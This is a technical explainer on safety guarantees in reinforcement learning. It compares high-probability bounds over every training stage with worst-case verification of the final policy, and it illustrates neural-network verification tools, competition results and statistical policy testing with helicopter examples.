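# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning: high-probability bounds on every stage of training, compared with worst-case verification of the final policy

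## What is guaranteed, and for which policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. For example, an agent might learn to land a small robot helicopter on a pad. The state is the helicopter's position, height, tilt and speed, and the actions are rotor settings. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one flight, which ends with a landing, a crash or the time limit. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and a quick landing near the centre of the pad earns the most. Training changes the policy over many flights to increase the total reward.

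At the start, the agent does not know how the helicopter responds to its rotors. It has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the best known one to find out whether they are. The simplest method is to pick a random action occasionally and the best known action the rest of the time. In a simulator, this uses only computing time. On a real aircraft, a random rotor setting two metres above the ground can end in a crash, and García and Fernández (2015) warned in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such exploration may crash a helicopter constantly. An agent that explores at random can identify a dangerous state only after visiting it, and a helicopter cannot recover from a crash by itself.

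García and Fernández (2015) defined safe reinforcement learning to cover safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a designer can ask for safety during training, after it, or both. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration as a research problem. They noted that engineers can often hard-code ways to avoid dangers, such as an override that spins a robot helicopter's propellers to gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They thought it unlikely that anyone could guard against every failure this way for an agent that runs a power grid.

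In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let an agent explore grid maps as long as it could return to its starting point with at least a probability chosen by the user. On one map, a step east leads towards much more informative ground, but one of the five possible heights of an unknown square would block the way back, so the step is safe with probability 0.8. The agent takes the step if the user accepts enough risk, but not if the user demands certainty.

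### Reward, cost and three safety rules

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action and not on what happened before. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward:

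J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The expectation averages over all the flights π could produce. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A designer could express safety in the reward, by subtracting points for a crash, but then enough reward elsewhere can make up for crashing. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 and a budget d, and the agent has to maximise J_r(π) subject to

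J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping safety separate from reward stops agents from getting high reward through harmful behaviour.

Expected cost is one of several ways to write a safety rule. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven, and comparing three of them shows most of the differences.

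- **Never enter an unsafe state.** With S_U for the set of unsafe states, s_t must stay outside S_U at every step of every run. This permits no crash, and it also rules out a policy that has not crashed yet but could.
- **Keep the violation probability of a run below ε.** The chance that a run enters S_U at least once must be at most ε. With ε = 0.001, one flight in a thousand may crash. A brief violation counts the same as a long one.
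- **Keep expected cost within a budget.** J_c(π) must be at most d. Any single flight may be as costly as you like, provided that the other flights are cheap enough to bring the average down.

The budget suits harms that add up, such as wear or energy use, but staying within it on average still allows some runs to exceed it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that uses less than a full battery on average can still run out on some trips. Requiring every run to stay within budget prevents this. Wachi and colleagues show in their survey that this requirement is equivalent to subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs and never incurring a cost larger than what remains. If later costs are discounted, the remaining budget must be rescaled.

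The second and third rules are closely related. Suppose that each unsafe step has cost 1, each safe step has cost 0, and γ = 1. Then J_c(π) is the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most that number, so a policy that meets the budget d = ε also has a violation probability of at most ε. However, a policy with a violation probability of at most ε can still exceed the budget. For example, a helicopter that hits the ground on one flight in a hundred, and then lies there for fifty steps, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps.

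*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this conversion into the cost function. In an episode of T + 1 steps, an unsafe state costs 1 − ε/(T+1) and a safe one costs −ε/(T+1). The total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus ε, so if a policy's expected total is at most zero, its violation probability is at most ε. This holds exactly for γ = 1. With a discount, the violation probability can exceed ε by an amount of order εT(1−γ), unless the designer tightens the cost to compensate.

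The overshoot is harmless when γ is very close to 1 and can be serious otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a helicopter that crashes at step 200 of every flight, at a cost of 1, has a discounted cost of 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so its policy passes with a budget of 0.15. Averages over time have a similar weakness. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the steps of a run, and notes that a high average is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. If every flight has 100 steps and exactly one of them is unsafe, the average is 0.99 even though every flight breaks the rule.

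Stricter rules usually reduce reward, so nobody recommends the first rule for everything. If a crash would destroy the machine, though, an expected-cost budget with a large d or a strong discount poorly represents what the designer wants.

### The final policy and the policies before it

A safety rule still leaves open which policies have to obey it. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define a learning process as a sequence of policies π_0, π_1, ..., π_m, from the first one that the agent runs to the one that training returns. Write Safe(π) for "policy π obeys the chosen rule". A check of the final policy establishes

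Safe(π_m).

Safety at every stage is the stronger statement

Safe(π_i) for all i with 0 ≤ i ≤ m.

If every policy in training is safe, then the final policy is safe, but a safe final policy can follow an unsafe one. Suppose an agent is learning to land a helicopter. Its first policy, π_0, descends so slowly that it never hits the ground hard. The agent then finds that speed earns reward, and π_1 drops fast and crashes on a third of its flights. From those crashes the agent learns to brake at three metres, and π_2 lands quickly and without damage. Safe(π_2) holds but Safe(π_1) does not. An inspector who receives π_2 would be right to certify it, however many helicopters the agent wrecked in training.

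The requirement of safety at every stage applies only to policies that act in the real world, so π_1 would not need a guarantee if it had flown only in a simulator. One way to meet the requirement is to keep every policy out of the real world until training is over. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded flights takes no risks while it learns. But Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the first real flight is still risky, because the recordings may not match the conditions the new policy meets.

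Training also does not always have a clear end. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising harm from the learning process itself, and cites companies that advertise using data from deployed self-driving cars to fine-tune their algorithms. A car in such a fleet runs an intermediate policy π_i on a public road.

García and Fernández observed that most methods that change the agent's objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for safety during training. Nine years later, the survey by Wachi and colleagues recorded whether each method's guarantee holds during training or only after convergence. Among the methods that learn by acting under an expected-cost budget, it listed only one, DOPE, with a guarantee during training. Of the eight methods it listed for a fixed limit on the cost of every step, seven had such a guarantee.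 This difference makes sense because an agent can check a per-step limit before it acts, whereas the expected cost of a policy depends on everything that might happen afterwards.

In newer work, Wendl and colleagues set the stricter requirement that J_c(π_n) ≤ d, where d is the budget, for every episode n. They allow the agent to lose reward while it learns, and they measure that loss as regret.

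### Worst-case and high-probability guarantees

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no behaviour allowed by an environment model breaks the safety rule. Anderson and colleagues model the environment as a function P#(s, a) that returns a set of possible next states, which must contain every next state that can really occur. A policy is safe if no chain of such states, from any possible start, leads into the unsafe set S_U. Verifiers usually prove this with an invariant, a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

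A worst-case proof covers every disturbance the model allows, regardless of its probability. If the model allows gusts of up to ten metres per second, the proof covers a flight that meets the most damaging of these gusts at every step. The proof no longer applies if a gust reaches eleven metres per second.

An old complaint about worst-case reasoning, which García and Fernández record for reward criteria, is that it gives full weight to severe events that are extremely rare and may never happen, so the resulting policies tend to be too pessimistic. Anderson and colleagues take the opposite view for robots, arguing that one unsafe action, however improbable, can set off a cascade of failures that harm people and cost a lot of money. Which view is right depends on how much harm a failure would do and on how tight the model P# can be made, since almost every policy counts as unsafe under a model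 that allows almost anything.

A high-probability guarantee starts instead from data and assumptions about how the data arise. Because data can be misleading, the guarantee may fail with probability up to δ. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) follows the usual two-step proof. It first shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent's estimates stay within stated error margins for all states and at all times. It then shows that the agent never leaves the safe states if the estimates stay within those margins. The proof also assumes that the agent initially knows some safe states and how quickly safety can change from one state to the next.

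Once the good event holds, the rest of the argument can be as strict as any worst-case proof. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, keep a confidence set of environment models consistent with the data, and define the pessimistic cost of a cautious policy as its cost under the worst model in the set. The two kinds of guarantee are therefore more alike than their names suggest, since both are based on the worst member of a set. They differ in where the set comes from. A worst-case guarantee relies on an engineer to vouch that the set contains the true environment, while for a high-probability guarantee the agent builds the set from data, with a chance of up to δ that the true environment lies outside it.

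When the guarantee has to cover a whole learning process, the position of "for all" in the formula makes a large difference. Compare

P( Safe(π_i) for all i ) ≥ 1−δ

with

P( Safe(π_i) ) ≥ 1−δ for each i.

A guarantee that each policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ is weaker than a guarantee that all policies in a training run are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a training method produces 100 policies, exactly one of which is unsafe, at a uniformly random position. Each policy is safe with probability 0.99, so the per-policy guarantee holds for δ = 0.01. But every run contains an unsafe policy, so the probability that all 100 are safe is zero. Proofs that rely on a single high-probability event covering all of training establish the guarantee for the whole run. Separate tests of each new policy establish only the per-policy guarantee, unless the tester makes each test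 stricter to account for the number of tests.

Published theorems do not always make clear whether a probability bound covers all episodes jointly or each episode separately. Wendl and colleagues state that their algorithm satisfies the constraint with probability 1−δ "for every episode", which could mean either. They probably mean the stronger, joint guarantee, because the theorem relies on the true dynamics lying in all the confidence sets built so far.

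The failure probability δ is also easy to confuse with the violation probability ε. A typical statistical certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the test data, the policy breaks the safety rule on at most a fraction ε of its runs. If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.001, the testing procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a helicopter policy that crashes on more than one flight in a thousand. The 5% is not the helicopter's crash rate, and if the procedure does approve such a policy, the certificate puts no upper limit on that policy's crash rate.

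The chance of a false certificate arises only once, when the data are collected, but the risk ε applies to every flight. Over 10,000 flights, a true certificate still allows ten crashes on average.

The same letter can mean different things in different papers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses δ for the violation probability, while Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the required level of safety, so in their paper δ = 1 is the most cautious setting.

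The guarantee "expected cost within budget, with probability 1−δ" does not limit the cost of any single run, because it averages over runs (in J_c) and over data sets (in δ). Suppose a crash costs 100, a clean flight costs nothing, costs are undiscounted, and d = 1. A policy that crashes once in a hundred flights has an expected cost of exactly 1, which is within budget. Over 500 training flights with such policies, we should expect five crashes, even though J_c(π_n) ≤ d holds in every episode, as guaranteed. The budget does limit the probability of a bad run, since a run costs x or more with probability at most d/x. A designer who can accept only one crash in ten thousand flights would therefore have to set d to 0.01.

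### The four combinations

A safety guarantee can cover every policy used during training or only the final one, and in either case it can be a high-probability bound or a worst-case proof. Discussions of the subject often associate statistical bounds with training and worst-case proofs with the final policy, but the definitions don't require this. The combinations differ mainly in what someone has to know before the agent starts.

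| Policies covered | Kind of guarantee | What it establishes | What someone must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy | Worst-case | No behaviour that the environment model allows takes π_m into an unsafe state | An environment model that contains everything the real environment can do |
| Final policy | Statistical | With probability at least 1−δ, the violation probability of π_m is at most ε | That the test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment |
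| Every stage | Worst-case | No π_i can reach an unsafe state under the environment model | The same kind of model before training starts, and a first policy with a safety proof (Anderson and colleagues) |
| Every stage | Statistical | With probability at least 1−δ, all the π_i obey the rule | A safe fallback policy, limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change, and the type of noise (Wendl and colleagues) |

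Both kinds of every-stage guarantee need something safe to start from, whatever the algorithm. García and Fernández argued that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all harm without some outside knowledge, because it can learn about a danger from its own experience only after meeting it. A test of the final policy avoids this requirement only if crashes happen somewhere harmless, such as a simulator or a padded test hall, because a statistical test on real flights puts a helicopter at risk each time.

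## Verifying the final policy against a known model

Once training is over, a verifier can try to prove that the final policy is safe. The verifier is a program that takes the trained network, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a model of the environment. It computes where the system could go from all the starting states at once, instead of simulating one run at a time. The reachable set R_t contains the states the system can be in after t steps, and the policy is safe if no R_t contains an unsafe state.

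### A small example

Suppose a helicopter hovers between two walls, and x is its distance in metres from the midpoint. At every step the trained policy moves it halfway back to the middle, u = −0.5x, and a gust moves it by w, at most 0.1 m either way. The next position is

x′ = x + u + w = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The helicopter starts somewhere in [−1, 1] and hits a wall when |x| exceeds 1.5. If |x| is at most b now, it is at most 0.5b + 0.1 one step later, so the bound shrinks from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and then approaches 0.2.

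These bounds cover only as many steps as the verifier computes, but here one step is enough. Every state in [−1, 1] leads to a state in [−0.6, 0.6], so a helicopter that starts in [−1, 1] can never leave it, which makes [−1, 1] an invariant. It contains every starting state and no unsafe one, so under this model the policy is safe for any number of steps.

The proof works for gusts of up to 0.75 m. If gusts can reach W, the set [−b, b] is an invariant when 0.5b + W ≤ b, or W ≤ 0.5b, and the largest such set between the walls has b = 1.5. At W = 0.75, the bound on the helicopter's distance from the center climbs from 1 to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, and never passes 1.5. At W = 0.8, it climbs to 1.3, 1.45 and 1.525, so three gusts of 0.8 m in the same direction can push the helicopter into a wall at the third step. If the engineer assumed a limit of 0.1 m and the true limit is 0.8 m, the original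 proof is still correct for its model, but the helicopter can crash.

A verifier can stop with an invariant, with a counterexample (a run that the model allows and that reaches an unsafe state), or with no answer, because time ran out or its bounds were too loose. If it has computed 50 safe reachable sets without finding an invariant, it has proved safety for only 50 steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how the tool CORA looks for a counterexample first. CORA simulates random runs, and if one breaks the safety rule, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof. If no run breaks the rule, CORA tries to prove safety.

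### Bounds on a neural network

Most trained policies are neural networks, and the exact reachable sets of a large network are usually too complicated to compute. The verifier therefore computes a simpler set that contains the reachable set, such as a box. If the box contains no unsafe states, then none are reachable. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe states in the box may lie outside the reachable set.

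The helicopter policy can be written as a tiny network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, and two of them are enough here:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through each neuron separately. For x in [−1, 1], both neurons output something in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the upper bound on x + u + w is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. This is beyond the wall, although the true maximum is 0.6. The bound is too large because the method doesn't account for u being negative whenever x is positive. Over the next two steps the bound grows to 2.5 and then 3.85, while the true maximum shrinks.

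Linear bound propagation keeps track of how u depends on x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Putting these lines into the formula for the next position gives

x′ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.35.

The right-hand side is at most 1.1 with α = 0 and at most 0.6 with α = 1, and the second bound is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises such bounds by gradient ascent. It won the field's annual competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

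If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Even with plain intervals, treating [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately lowers the helicopter's bound from 1.6 to 1.1, which proves that it avoids the walls for one step. Four equal pieces lower the bound to 0.85, which lies inside [−1, 1] and so proves the invariant. Branch and bound automates this by computing bounds for each piece, dropping the pieces it has proved safe, and splitting the rest again. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four pieces per variable, twelve variables produce almost 17 million pieces. Modern verifiers therefore also split on neurons, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases because a ReLU is linear in each.

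### One decision or a whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many steps, and how strong their guarantee is. The most mature tools check one decision. The user specifies a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, and the verifier checks whether the network f maps any input in X to an output in Y. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a noise limit of the true one, and the robot must not choose "forward" for any of them. This check needs no model of the environment, so a general-purpose verification tool for neural networks is enough.

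The check can be written as a satisfiability problem or a reachability problem. In the satisfiability formulation, the verifier writes the network and the failure as logical constraints and searches for an input that meets them all. Any solution is a counterexample, which gives the engineer a concrete failing input for debugging. If no solution exists, the policy is safe on X. In the reachability formulation, the verifier computes a set that contains every output f(x) for x in X. The policy is safe on X if that set does not overlap Y and unsafe if it lies entirely inside Y. If the two partly overlap, the verifier has to tighten the bounds or split X.

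A policy can pass a check on each decision and still fail over a whole run, because small errors add up. A whole-run check therefore feeds each action into the environment model and the resulting states back into the policy. Sasaki and colleagues include VerticalCAS, an aircraft example in which neural networks advise a pilot every second to climb, descend or carry on. A run is unsafe if the aircraft comes within 100 feet vertically of an intruder at any of ten steps. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice, but some tools cannot handle every choice, so the benchmark allows them to be run with a single rule for choosing the acceleration.

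With a pilot who always takes the middle acceleration, CORA proved safety for starting climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and found violations at −25.5 and −28.5. With a pilot who always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, only −19.5 remained safe. The networks were the same in both cases, so the different results at −22.5 were due only to the pilot model. Even the harsher model does not cover every pilot, because the most dangerous acceleration at one step may not be the most dangerous over ten steps.

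Whole-run checks can also cover rules about the order of events, such as "visit the charger before the battery runs out". The verifier then has to track which part of the rule the agent has already fulfilled, and Marzari and colleagues warn that adding this tracking to the model can make it exponentially larger.

Their survey also describes methods that map all the inputs on which a policy fails, which helps an engineer decide where to collect more training data. On a small collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. A probabilistic method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster map is probably good enough for debugging, but it cannot establish that the rest of the state space is safe.

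### Why the problem is hard

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe policy as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the helicopter example showed. For ReLU networks, a verifier can be complete if it splits on every neuron, because the network is linear once each neuron's case is fixed. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

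Clever methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably no method can avoid them for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such formulas in time polynomial in their length, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

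To turn a formula into a network, we give the network one input xᵢ per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause above becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)), which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons. The second output, y₂, is the sum over all variables of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is zero only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. We call an output unsafe if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network can produce an unsafe output exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

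This network has one hidden layer and makes one decision. Verifying T steps requires analyzing T uses of the policy, with the environment model applied between consecutive uses.

NP-hardness limits only the worst case. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, and the tool NNV settled 18.

Soundness also depends on the software. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 50 problems that all have counterexamples, many of them hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA wrongly reported 18 of the problems as proved, and NeuralSAT, the competition's runner-up, wrongly reported 12. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

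### Policies that choose at random

Some policies are stochastic: in each state they give every action a probability and then draw one. A rule that no run may ever fail is often too strict for them, because one unlikely draw can break it. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. In their setting the environment is known and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Write E(s, a) for the state that follows action a in state s. The probability of failure within k steps is then

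p_k(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · p_{k−1}(E(s, a)),

with p_k(s) = 1 for an unsafe state and p_0(s) = 0 for a safe one.

There are infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group them into regions. For each region and action, an optimiser finds the highest and lowest scores the network can give the action, which yield a range of probabilities. The verifier then assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those ranges at every step. For example, suppose that in every region the probability of a crash-causing action lies between 0.01 and 0.02. Over seven steps, the verifier's bound is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 0.13, even if the true probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07. Smaller regions give narrower ranges and a tighter bound, but take longer.

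The method bounds the violation probability ε without a failure probability δ. It samples the network at 1,000 points to choose where to split a region. The optimiser computes the bounds, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot make the guarantee false. Marzari and colleagues use "probabilistic" both for methods that propagate probabilities through a model and for methods that sample runs, but only the sampling methods risk drawing misleading data.

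Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For a bouncing ball that the agent must keep moving, they proved a failure probability of zero over 20 steps. When they used rectangular regions and a shortcut that merges states, the upper bound on the failure probability for the same task was 0.63, all of it due to over-approximation. In a cruise-control task, the bound over seven steps ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes of computation to 0.031 after 152 minutes. For an inverted pendulum, it was 0.057 over six steps. These were typically the longest horizons they could check within three hours. A bound of 3% over seven steps is far too weak to certify a car, although the true risk may be much smaller.

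### How large a problem verifiers can solve

The 2025 competition gives a good picture of single-decision checks. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. However, 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small networks, and without it the share falls to 92%. Results varied widely between benchmarks:

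| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% |
| Images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% |

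Verification has improved considerably on ACAS Xu, where the original checks took between seconds and days and some never finished. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. The image and transformer benchmarks also exclude many easy problems, so these percentages understate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary input. The next VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026.

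Two benchmarks concern controllers directly. One tests whether a learned certificate describes a true invariant over the whole state space, which had two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its problems, half of them with counterexamples. The other tests the stability of a simulated quadrotor with six inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems. A small neural network replaces the quadrotor's physics in that benchmark, so the proofs apply to the system as modeled by that network.

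Checks of a whole run are still limited to much smaller problems. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with up to 12 state variables. CORA attempted 23 problems, proved 14 safe or successful, found counterexamples for 7, and gave no answer on 2. The largest success was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height within five seconds of flight. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the set of starting states was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

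Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmarks for whole-run checks an open problem. This competition has offered a shared set of benchmarks for years, but many of its controllers learned by imitating an existing controller. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for only two of the benchmarks. In one of those two, a spacecraft has to obey a speed limit for 40 seconds while it docks. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew so large that the tool gave no answer. The same effect made the interval bounds grow from 1.6 to 3.85 in the helicopter example, and it may not indicate anything about whether the controller is safe.

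### Training a policy that is easier to verify

The other benchmark with reinforcement learning is a robot that must drive around an obstacle to a goal. It has two controllers with the same architecture, one of which comes from standard training. The designers trained the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, so that small changes in the state have less effect on the action. CORA proved both correct, but it needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. The way a network was trained can therefore matter as much as its size for verification time.

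In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train control policies to be easy to verify. At each training iteration, they compute boxes around the reachable sets with CROWN, a fast form of linear bound propagation. The loss has terms, computed from these boxes, for reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and keeping the boxes small. Because the boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, gradient descent can shrink them. The training needs no reward signal from the environment, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but a designer could add similar terms to an ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

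For a simple wheeled vehicle, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies of the same kind, one with a large weight on box size and one with a small weight. The two vehicles moved almost identically, and their true reachable sets were nearly the same, but the boxes were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight. A fast verifier could therefore prove much more about that policy, with little loss in performance.

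Another loss term penalizes boxes that keep moving. With this term, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves an invariant in the same way as [−0.6, 0.6] inside [−1, 1]. The invariant was about 5.5 units wide and the goal region inside it was 1 unit wide, so the vehicle provably stays near the goal but not necessarily in it. The method also worked over 20 steps for a quadrotor model with six state variables, using a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons.

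The loss terms only penalize violations, so training can end with a policy that still breaks the rule, and the designer has to check the final policy. The intermediate policies have no guarantee either, but this is harmless here because they act only inside the model.

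## Testing each new policy on samples

Without an environment model, a tester can still run a policy and count its violations. If the violation probability is ε or higher, then n independent runs are all safe with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The tester therefore picks a number of runs n such that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

and approves the policy only if all n runs are safe. A policy that crashes more often than ε then passes with probability at most δ.

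For δ = 5%, the tester needs 299 flights to rule out a crash rate of 1%, 2,995 flights for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The number of flights is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many flights. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra flights. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.05% only raises the number from 299 to 757.

These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, the number of state variables or the length of a flight, although increasing any of the three slows a verifier down. But if all 299 flights took place on calm days, the result does not apply to windy ones.

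A tester who demands a perfect record will reject many good policies. A policy that crashes on one flight in a thousand has a 26% chance of failing the 299-flight test. The tester could instead plan 473 flights and allow one crash, which gives the same guarantee and fails the same policy only 8% of the time. But the tester has to choose the rule in advance. If the tester plans 299 flights, sees one crash and then extends the test to 473, the policy gets two chances to pass, which raises the maximum chance of passing an unsafe policy from 5% to about 7.6%.

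The bigger problem is that testing a policy requires running it before anyone knows whether it is safe. A policy that crashes on a third of its flights destroys a helicopter after three test flights on average. If training produces 100 such policies, the test will almost certainly reject them all, but it will destroy 100 helicopters in the process.

### Estimating a new policy from old flights

A tester can avoid flying the new policy by using flights that an older policy has already made. Write π_b for the old policy, π_e for the new one, and μ for the distribution of starting states. A run τ under a policy π has probability

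μ(s_0) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The importance weight of a run is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The starting and transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

w(τ) = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

The tester knows both policies, so they can compute w without a model of the environment. If R(τ) is the return of run τ, the average of w(τ)R(τ) over old flights is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. This works only if the old policy chooses at random and has a nonzero probability of taking each action that the new one might take.

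Suppose the old policy descends fast on 10% of its flights and the new one on 50%. A fast flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a slow one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Of 10,000 flights under the old policy, 1,000 were fast. Twenty of the fast flights crashed, and none of the slow ones did. The estimated crash rate of the new policy is 20 × 5 / 10,000 = 1%. We should expect this, because 2% of fast flights crash and half of the new policy's flights are fast.

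When a flight contains many decisions, the weights multiply, so most end up close to zero and a few become enormous. If the policy faces the same choice at each of ten steps, a flight with ten fast choices gets a weight of almost ten million, but the old policy produces such a flight only once in ten billion. The variance of the weight is about 27,000, so the tester would need 2.7 million flights to bring the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1. If the new policy instead chose the fast descent 12% of the time, the variance would be about 0.05, and five flights would give the same standard error. Old data can therefore test only small changes to a policy.

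### Proposing a candidate and testing it once

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a training method based on this estimate. The paper calls a policy safe if its expected return is at least some baseline, such as the return of the policy already in use. A designer who cares about crashes can set R = 1 for a run without a crash and R = 0 for a run with one, so that the expected return is the probability of avoiding a crash.

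Their strictest test uses a lower bound from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three authors. Let X_i be the weighted return of run i. The tester replaces every X_i above a cap c by c, and computes the mean m and sample variance v of the capped values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at least

m − √(2v·ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

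Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid however large the uncapped weights are. A lower cap shrinks the last term but discards more of the estimate, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose c.

This bound needs many flights to confirm that a policy meets a strict safety rule. Even if the new policy were identical to the old one and no flight had crashed, the last term alone would require 862 flights to rule out a 1% crash rate at δ = 5%, while direct testing takes 299. Thomas and colleagues also tried two tighter tests, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. They call methods that use these tests "semi-safe" because both tests rely on approximations that can fail. On artificial data with a heavy tail, the strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap was wrong about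 5% of the time, as intended.

The search for a better policy also needs data, which must be separate from the test data. If the method tests two unsafe candidates on the same runs and accepts whichever passes, the probability of accepting an unsafe policy can rise from δ to 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two candidates. The method therefore puts a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set. It searches the training set for the policy with the best predicted return among those it predicts will pass, then tests only that candidate on the test set. If the candidate fails, the method returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

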